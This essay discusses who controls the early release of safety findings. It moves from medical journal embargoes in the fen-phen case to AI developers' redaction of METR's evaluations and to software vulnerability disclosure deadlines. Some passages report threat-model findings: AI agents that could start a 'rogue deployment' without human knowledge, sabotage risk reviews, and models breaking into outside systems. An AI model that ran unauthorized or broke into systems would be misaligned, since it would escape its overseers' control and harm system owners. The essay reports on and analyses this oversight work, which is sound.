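The best-known use of the Journal's exemption involved diet pills. The FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine separately as appetite suppressants, but it had never approved the combination, known as fen-phen, that doctors often prescribed. In 1996 US doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs.

Connolly, Crary and colleagues (1997), in *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine*, described how doctors came to suspect that the diet drug combination fen-phen damaged heart valves. In May 1996 a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota repaired a leaking valve in a 41-year-old woman and noticed that it was glistening white. It looked like a valve damaged by ergotamine, a migraine drug, but she had never taken any. By July her doctors knew that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months. Kolata (1997), in *2 Popular Diet Pills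 Linked to Problems With Heart Valves*, reported that the surgeon asked the clinic's pharmacy whether anyone had linked the diet drugs to valve problems and was told that no one had.

In January 1997 the Mayo Clinic saw another patient with valve damage who had taken fen-phen. The same month, a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, called to ask whether there was a known connection between the two. Technicians at his hospital had found oddly shaped valves in 12 patients, all of whom had taken the drugs. By the end of April the two centres had 24 cases, all in women. Eight of the women also had high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and five had needed heart surgery.

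The Journal planned to publish the report on August 28, but its editors lifted their restrictions and the doctors announced their findings on July 8, 51 days early. Gregory Curfman, the deputy editor, told the New York Times that the Journal didn't do this often, but that with an important public health message "we shouldn't be sitting on it". The FDA wrote to thousands of doctors, asking them to report similar cases. It said it knew of 33 women with heart problems after taking the pills, but had no conclusive evidence that the drugs had caused the problems.

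Critics accused the editors of scaring the public with weak evidence. Connolly and colleagues had no comparison group and had come across the cases during routine care, so they couldn't say how common the problem was. They wrote only that the treatment "may be associated with" valve disease. Some of the first coverage went further. CNN's *Study* (1997) reported that afternoon that fen-phen "can cause heart disease in some patients". The Times reported 18 million prescriptions a month instead of 18 million a year, because the Mayo Clinic had given it the wrong figure.

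As the editors had hoped, the warning led doctors to report more cases to the FDA, and in September the agency had fenfluramine and a close relative, dexfenfluramine, taken off the market. But the danger may have been smaller than people first feared. Eating Disorders Review described a 1998 study by Christina Wee and colleagues at Harvard, who found 34 users with heart scans from before they took the drugs. Two of the 34 had new or worse valve disease afterwards. With so few patients, the true rate could have been anywhere from below 1 percent to close to 20 percent.

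The exemption sped up only the last part of this process, because it applies to papers submitted to a journal. It doesn't help while doctors are still collecting cases and deciding whether they have anything to report. Fourteen months passed between the first operation and the public warning. For much of that time the doctors had only one case, but by January 1997 doctors at two centres knew of 14 similar patients.

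### When to warn early

Whether to release a finding early depends on how likely it is to be true and on what people will do when they hear it. Let p be the chance that the finding is true. Let B be the harm that an earlier warning prevents if it is true, after subtracting anything patients lose by acting on it. Let C be the harm that the earlier warning does if the finding is false. Early release is right if

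p × B > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when p = C / (B + C), so an editor should release the finding if its probability of being true is higher than that.

The prescription rate and dates in this example come from the fen-phen case, and the other numbers are invented. At the 1996 rate, doctors would have written about 2.5 million prescriptions in the 51 days between July 8 and August 28. If each prescription covered a month's supply of one drug, together they would have supplied about 1.26 million months of the two-drug treatment. If an early warning had persuaded half the patients to stop, it would have prevented about 630,000 of those months.

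Suppose also that, if the finding is true, the pills cause one serious case of valve disease for every 1,000 months of treatment, so the warning prevents 630 cases. But patients lose the benefit of the pills. If losing 20,000 months of treatment is as bad as one serious case, that loss equals about 30 cases. B is then 630 minus 30, or 600, and C is 30. The editors should release the report early if they think the finding has more than about a 5 percent chance of being true.

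The evidence was probably stronger than that. Jeffrey Isner, a cardiologist at Tufts, told Kolata that he had seen only one patient with this kind of valve damage in 20 years of practice, and two medical centres had now found 24. The link also had a plausible mechanism, since fenfluramine acts on serotonin and doctors had seen the same damage in patients with tumours that release serotonin.

The threshold would be higher for a drug that patients needed more. If a heart drug prevented one death for every two that doctors suspected it of causing, the threshold would be 50 percent instead of 5, and 24 cases without a comparison group might not be enough.

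The editors said they hurried partly because millions of people were taking the pills. In this calculation, the number of users doesn't affect the threshold, because it multiplies the harm of a late warning and the harm of a false alarm equally. The number does matter when a warning requires a fixed amount of work, such as writing to thousands of doctors, which would be hard to justify for a drug with only a few hundred users.

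C also depends on what happens during the wait. The Journal had already scheduled the fen-phen paper for August 28, so early release could only have brought a false alarm forward by 51 days. If the paper had still been under review, reviewers might have found a fatal flaw, and without early release the public would never have heard the claim. C would then include all the treatment that patients gave up until someone corrected the mistake. Early release is therefore easiest to defend for a paper that has passed review and is awaiting publication.

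People can also misuse a true finding, and B should take this into account. *Information flows affecting coverage of medical research in the UK quality press*, a British thesis, recounts reports of people buying aspirin in bulk to protect their hearts after the aspirin story broke in 1988. The aspirin paper and its accompanying editorial had advised against this because long-term use can cause internal bleeding. But most newspapers ran the story only a day or two early, so many people would probably have done the same after the official release.

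### Delays and false alarms

Journals sometimes hold a health warning even after reviewers have approved it. On July 16, 2007, newspapers reported on a study that found higher rates of breast cancer among women who ate grapefruit. The British Journal of Cancer had accepted the study almost a month earlier. In Times Higher Education, Bob Ward blamed such delays partly on production queues but also on marketing, because a journal may get no credit if its authors talk to reporters before publication. He wanted journals to release manuscripts as soon as they accept them.

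Ward was right that the public didn't benefit from any extra scrutiny during the wait, but the wait probably did little harm. Eating grapefruit for another month could hardly have changed anyone's risk of cancer much. If the finding had been released early and turned out to be wrong, women who gave up grapefruit for that month would also have lost very little.

The hormone study that researchers stopped in 2002 is more troubling. AJR reported that the letters telling volunteers to stop taking the pills were due to arrive the day before JAMA's embargo ended. The researchers may have needed time to prepare the letters, and they would not have wanted volunteers to learn the news from television. Even so, the timing suggests that the journal's schedule influenced when volunteers learned of their risk. B was large for them, and a private letter would not have alarmed the general public.

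Waiting for peer review doesn't rule out a false alarm. In 1990 The Lancet published a study that suggested women with breast cancer had worse survival if they attended the Bristol Cancer Help Centre, a British charity offering complementary therapies. Some women withdrew from the centre, and others became anxious. Specialists then found flaws that the journal's reviewers had missed. According to *Information flows affecting coverage of medical research in the UK quality press*, reporters who waited another three months would have had a better chance of getting the story right. If the study had been sound, though, the delay would have exposed women to a harmful centre for three more months.

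### Authors who kept quiet

The exemption can work only if authors know about it and are willing to use it. In *Medical Researchers and the Media*, Wilkes and Kravitz (1992) surveyed first authors whose research papers had appeared in JAMA and the New England Journal in 1989, and 367 of the 397 replied. Wilkes and Kravitz asked them whether they would discuss an accepted but unpublished paper with a Washington Post reporter.

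Forty-eight percent said no. Of these, 52 percent cited their own ethical standards and 42 percent said that most journals forbade it. Of those who said yes, 82 percent would first try to get the editor's permission, and only 10 percent (about 5 percent of all the authors) would talk without hesitation.

The authors weren't acting only out of fear. Eighty-two percent knew of the Ingelfinger Rule, and 80 percent of those agreed with it. But far more of them thought it protected journals' publication rights (86 percent) than thought it protected the public (54 percent).

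The survey is a limited test of the exemption. The papers came out before the 1991 editorial, and Wilkes and Kravitz asked about an ordinary paper, not an urgent one. They also surveyed only authors who had published in a leading journal. Researchers still hoping to do so might have been more nervous.

Later examples suggest that the editorial did not end the problem. In 1996 Nathaniel Landau planned to tell an international AIDS conference in Vancouver about an important finding on how HIV enters white blood cells. Wehrwein reports that Landau decided not to because the editors of *Cell*, which was about to publish his paper, told him he shouldn't. The New England Journal's exception for conference talks did not help him, since each journal sets its own rules.

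The rule made hype more likely when authors read it more strictly than the editors intended. The Journal did not object to authors answering reporters' questions to clarify a public talk. But the American journalist David Perlman complained in 1992 that most authors thought they couldn't help reporters with technical points, or even offer the cautions that might prevent "'breakthrough' headlines".

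Drug companies also worried about releasing results before publication, and knowing the journals' exceptions did not settle what a company could safely announce. In *Exh 62 Emails Regarding Update on American College Neuropsychopharmacology ACNP Press Releases*, someone circulated the New England Journal and JAMA policies and listed the exceptions, including results "urgent to public health". The writer warned that long, detailed press releases would count as prior release, then asked what was making a colleague "apprehensive about pre-publication".

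The rule could also be an excuse for silence. Angell told Wehrwein that some researchers had cited it because they didn't want to talk to reporters. An author or company with bad news about its own product could do the same, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was being cautious or hiding the problem.

### The editors' judgement

Authors who asked for an exemption depended on an editor's judgement. Kassirer barred the Journal's editors from having financial interests in the products they handled, so those who released the fen-phen report had no money at stake in the pills. They gave up only a little exclusivity, because CNN and the New York Times both named the Journal in their stories.

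The Journal had more difficulty finding outside experts without ties to industry. In 1996 it published an editorial favouring obesity drugs such as dexfenfluramine, then learned that the authors had been consultants to the industry. Kassirer and Angell criticised them in print and tightened the policy. Kassirer said the Journal sometimes had to approach six people to find one who could write an editorial, because some companies tried to hire every investigator in a field. An editor who needs advice on whether a drug risk is urgent may have the same difficulty.

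Editors can also disagree about what is urgent. In 2002 researchers compared papers that the New England Journal and The Lancet had rushed into publication with similar papers that the journals had not rushed. They found few substantial differences in urgency or importance for public health, although the sample was small. Kassirer, who had by then left the Journal, replied that such choices required judgement, which standard rules could not replace.

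Defenders of waiting argue that these problems seldom matter because few findings should change a patient's care within weeks. Doctors rarely have good reason to change a treatment because of a single study, and most would rather see the full paper first. The NIH's record supports this argument. NLM's *NIH Clinical Alerts and Advisories* lists 34 alerts and 9 advisories, or about two a year since the library began posting them, and the newest is from October 2011.

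The count covers only findings that NIH officials recognised as urgent in trials the NIH funded. It would have missed the fen-phen cases, which two groups of doctors noticed during routine care. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be about 20 a year across all of medicine, few enough for editors and officials to consider individually.

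## Who controls the release of safety findings at AI developers

A doctor with an urgent finding about a drug could request early release from a journal editor or a health official, neither of whom sold the drug. By contrast, a researcher at an AI developer has to ask the company that sells the model. External evaluators depend on the same company for access to the model, and sometimes for permission to publish. Developers can therefore already delay or cut many safety findings, even without an embargo on capability results.

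### Google DeepMind's six-month wait

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described a tougher vetting process, in which "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published.

Three former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to release papers that could help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. A current employee said the company had stopped research that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rival models, and had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation.

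A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, saying it routinely published such work after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. The person also said the new process spared researchers from working on papers DeepMind would never approve. DeepMind said that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

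The staff spoke anonymously, some of them may have resented losing a paper, and outsiders can't count papers that never appeared. Still, a six-month wait for strategic papers looks much like a self-imposed capability embargo. The main difference is that no outsider has to check anything during the wait. If the employee's account is right, the same approval process that protected trade secrets also blocked a comparison of the safety of two companies' models.

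### What evaluators agree to

External evaluators aren't employees of the developer, so a manager can't simply withhold their work. But they need models, data and interviews that only the developer can provide, and they sign a contract to get them. The contract sets out what evaluators may see, what they must keep confidential, whether the developer reads the draft, what it may cut, and whether it can stop publication.

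A developer can also refuse to let an outside institute test a model before release, which leaves the institute with no early findings for anyone to suppress. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked under several versions of these contracts. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist" in which OpenAI had confirmed facts about the model.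 Sato said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not verify that, but they knew from his list what kind of material was missing.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR later saw five passages Anthropic had removed from another public report. Seeing the removed text lets an evaluator judge whether it changes the argument, which readers of the public version cannot do.

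These arrangements haven't stopped METR from criticising a company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote in a review that May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

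### Four companies in one report

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, but none of them had the right to approve the report.

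METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small one in February and March 2026, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR was frank about the weaknesses of its process. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, for example because it disliked its private report. The four participants stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and withdrew.

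METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said that its work depends on good relationships with them. A medical reviewer who annoys one drug company can usually review papers about other companies' drugs, but there are only a few frontier AI developers.

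### The October 2026 terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom that year, amid several incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the private talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator based at one company from working at another at the same time.

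Those safeguards could weaken the findings as well as protect secrets. An engineer may be less candid about a safety problem while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator confined to one company can't easily report on four companies. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property. Experts also worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

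Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it couldn't release everything relevant to its safety work, because some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

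METR had published its own principles the day before. Under them, a company can still redact evidence, but METR can tell readers whether the company did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

Some reviews published later that month still followed older contracts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. Anthropic suggested changes after reading the draft, and the reviewers made small changes to the wording and method but none to their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence reviewers because they know about it as they write, but there is no sign that it did so here.

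| METR's work | What the company could do to the text | What readers learned about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report | METR staff later listed them |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Each company could withhold its non-public facts, but none could block the report | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | There were none |
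| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence |

### Measuring Anthropic's research speed

The November assessment was the hardest test of the new principles because it covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup is both a sign of capability and a possible danger.

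METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

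Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, during this period or earlier, and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict of interest review that person's work.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

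The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

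METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called that wider range a confidence interval, but it was the team's judgement, not a statistical result. Within hours, AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the limit to well-specified tasks.

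### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help its rivals speed up.

A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

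Anthropic also narrowed the investigation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. There was therefore no finding to redact, but METR still told readers about the dropped check. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

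The redacted evidence was not necessarily more alarming than the published conclusion. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it, though Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the full case was stronger than the one it could publish. The redactions also did not prevent an embarrassing headline, because METR published its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled.

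The missing evidence matters more for the question of why progress sped up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. He argues that researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase that as well. He uses a model in which

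progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company doubles its research computing power to match, progress doubles too. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes only 55 percent of that gain. Applying this share to METR's 80 percent gives AI a 44 percent share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

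AI may also deserve credit for the extra computing power, if Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers more productive. Whether it did depends on what was limiting the company's research. Anthropic redacted METR's details of those bottlenecks, so outsiders have to argue the question with an equation. The answer matters for policy because Tadepalli thinks it favours rules that limit computing power for research.

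### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Benzinga (2026) reported on August 14 that, in a new risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The company said it had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in the models.

METR read a private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

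The 1.97 and the 1.9 in METR's November estimate come from different measures, so they don't show that progress slowed in the autumn. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold, and the uncertainty was many times larger than that gap. Anthropic's sentence was accurate about its central estimate, but a reader could easily have thought the estimate was 1.3 or 1.5.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it already had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment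 and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording made a capability and its danger sound smaller than its private analysis did, which is closer to the opposite of hype. A check on overblown announcements might not have caught this. METR caught it because it had read both versions, but it could not tell the public until almost 12 weeks after the Benzinga story.

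### A request from Parliament

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full, unredacted text of METR's assessment.

On December 4, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the reply that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added, calling it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

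Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request separates publishing the details from giving them to a committee, which White's letter treated together. Competitors would all see published details, but they would learn what a committee was given only if someone leaked it. The medical reviewer who faxed a manuscript to a drug company showed that leaks can happen, and a committee of politicians and their staff may be harder to hold to confidentiality than one reviewer. But Anthropic had already accepted a similar risk with METR's staff, who might later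 work at a rival. It could also let the committee read the details under supervision instead of giving it a copy.

A Commons committee can formally demand documents but has little practical power to punish a company that refuses, especially one based abroad. Mowshowitz wanted the US Congress to see the full report and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. He was willing to accept the redactions if Anthropic would not have allowed the investigation without them. That is fair, because a developer may refuse access to an evaluator such as METR if it insists on publishing everything.

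### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September, before METR published the assessment, Cotra argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She objected to plans in which evaluators only verify a company's safety claims. She thought the claims were too vague to verify, and that the science of how people might lose control of AI was too young for an evaluator's verdict to settle much. She argued that evaluators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

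The first of her three reasons is that companies learn from one another mainly through public documents, since legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. If one company finds a good way to monitor its AI agents, others need enough detail to try it on their own systems. She said researchers at AI companies already read rivals' system cards and risk reports for this purpose, but find too little practical detail in them.

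Her second reason is that publication brings in scientists who don't work for any developer. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company employees do when AI advances faster. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would balance speed and safety differently.

The third concerns the evaluators. If METR publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated well. If it also explains its evidence and methods, they can find its mistakes, and a developer gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. Tadepalli's challenge to the 80 percent figure is an example of this scrutiny, and it shows how much harder scrutiny is when the evidence is missing.

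Anthropic has two replies to arguments like these. The first is that a detailed account of how to get around a safeguard could help an attacker. This is a strong reason to withhold some safety findings, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw. But it doesn't seem to explain the redactions in November. In the letter, White mentioned commercial sensitivity and the acceleration of other developers, but not attackers.

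The second part is that the details would help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This argument is partly commercial, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is also about safety, because if fast, AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing what makes it fast could spread the danger. As with the medical journals, withholding information may protect both the company's income and the public, and the company decides how much to withhold.

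The conflict is sharpest over Cotra's first reason. She wants companies to publish enough detail for a rival to copy their safety methods, but Anthropic fears that a rival will copy its research methods. A description of how a company monitors its agents would mostly help a rival with safety, while estimates of which algorithms improved training, and by how much, would mostly help it with research. Anthropic therefore has a much better reason to redact the estimates than the description, but outsiders can't tell from a table of missing topics whether the company cut only what it had to.

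Cotra accepts some redaction, writing that evaluators can't publish everything because they have limited time and have to respect intellectual property. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader of that report could still judge the evidence about as well as she could. In November, METR could not promise that readers would be able to do so.

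Two steps could narrow the gap without revealing trade secrets. A second evaluator could test METR's judgement by reading the full version and reporting whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic could also release some measures as ratios to an earlier year instead of raw figures. Neither step would address Cotra's second reason, because most scientists would still lack access to the full version.

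### What a longer review would add

METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published on November 5. Under the terms at the time, Anthropic could permanently remove evidence but couldn't stop METR from announcing its conclusions. A rule that made everyone wait before reporting what AI can do might take away that freedom, because a claim that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research is both a capability result and a warning.

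If METR had faced the six-month wait that the Financial Times described at DeepMind, it would have published at the end of April 2027. At 1.9 times its old rate of progress, Anthropic would have advanced as much during the wait as it used to in 11 months, and it would probably have replaced the models that METR's finding described. The wait wouldn't have restored any redacted evidence, and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have remained the main public account for more than eight months instead of less than three.

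A required wait would also give companies a respectable reason to stay silent, as the Ingelfinger Rule did for some medical researchers. A developer asked about a dangerous result could say that outsiders were still reviewing it. Meanwhile, the developer could prepare its defence, as GSK did before the rosiglitazone paper came out.

Developers do have good reasons to read a report before the public does. They can point out errors and spot secrets that an evaluator has disclosed by accident. METR gave the four companies one week to read the draft of the Frontier Risk Report, then corrected small inaccuracies and added some information they had supplied.

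## Embargoes that expire and laws that set disclosure deadlines

METR gave four companies a week to read its draft, and then it published. Under the Ingelfinger Rule, an author stays quiet until the journal is ready to publish, however long that takes. Computer security researchers also have to weigh a company's wish for time against a danger to the public, and many have settled on waiting until a fixed date. Lawmakers have since set deadlines for AI developers too, but most of these cover when a developer must tell a regulator about a problem, not when it must tell the public.

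### The 90-day deadline

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds one tells the software's maker privately, to give the maker time to fix it before attackers learn the details. Makers once decided how long to take, and researchers at Google worked that way for more than a decade, according to an FAQ from Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

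Project Zero therefore set a deadline. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, a company had 90 days to release a fix. If the company met that deadline, the team published the technical details 30 days after the fix, which gave people time to install the update. Otherwise, the team published them on day 90. A company could get 14 more days if it promised a fix within that time. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days.

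Project Zero reports that between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day extension. Only 60 missed both deadlines. About one fix in eight arrived during the extension, which suggests that many companies schedule their work around the deadline. One company responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team is assessing its own policy and has no comparison group, but the record is hard to reconcile with the old complaint that companies can't move any faster.

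Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, the longest being 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor chips.

The threat works because Project Zero can buy a phone, find a flaw and publish the details without the manufacturer's help or approval. METR can't investigate a developer's internal models without being given access, so it could enforce a deadline only as far as its access contract allowed. Project Zero also embarrasses companies that are slow to act, whereas the Ingelfinger Rule punished authors for speaking early.

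### Announcing a flaw without its details

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice includes the company that received the report, the affected product, the filing date and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The technical details stay secret until then.

The trial addresses a delay that the 90-day rule did not cover. A chip maker may fix its driver software promptly, but a phone owner stays exposed until the phone's manufacturer adds the fix to an update. Manufacturers that know a fix is coming can ask for it. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He admitted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to companies whose flaws nobody else can fix, but thought such companies were a minority.

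On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's public list showed 44 flaws still within their 90-day deadline, 33 of them in Apple's software. Six others had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of the six were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and the team had reported two of those on March 17, 231 days earlier. Google's researchers evidently don't hide Google's delays, but the list also shows that a deadline can't force a company to fix a flaw.

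An early notice like this would have been less useful in medicine. Patients taking fen-phen could protect themselves only if they knew which drug was suspected and what it might do. Someone who reads that Android has an unspecified flaw can do little except install the next update, so the notice mainly helps other companies and people who want to track how long a fix takes.

### When AI finds the flaws

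AI has made it much easier to find vulnerabilities, and in November 2026 Project Zero announced that it was replacing its 2021 policy. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have the same tools, so they can find the same flaw independently or work out almost immediately what a newly released fix repairs. Silvanovich concluded that the 30 days of silence after a fix no longer protected anyone and could create "a false sense of secrecy". Silvanovich also called the old timetable "clearly insufficient" and said companies had to fix flaws and get the fixes to users faster.

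Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines three days after Silvanovich's post. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. The 90-day wait was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, which the company no longer believes.

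A hypothetical example shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that an attacker finds a flaw that a researcher has already reported. After 90 days, the chance that an attacker has found it is about 9 percent. If AI raises the daily chance to 1 percent, the total reaches about 26 percent after 30 days and 60 percent after 90, and secrecy then mostly keeps the flaw from the people who could defend themselves.

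A shorter deadline helps only if companies can also fix flaws faster. If they can't, researchers will publish more flaws that have no fix. Project Zero used to argue that publishing unfixed flaws did little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took substantial skill and effort. That argument is weaker now that AI can do much of that work. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows companies a 14-day extension if they are making progress on a fix, and more time if the fix is unusually complex.

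### Anthropic's public ledger

The best public record of this strain comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports many of them to the maintainers of open-source software and tracks the reports in a public ledger.

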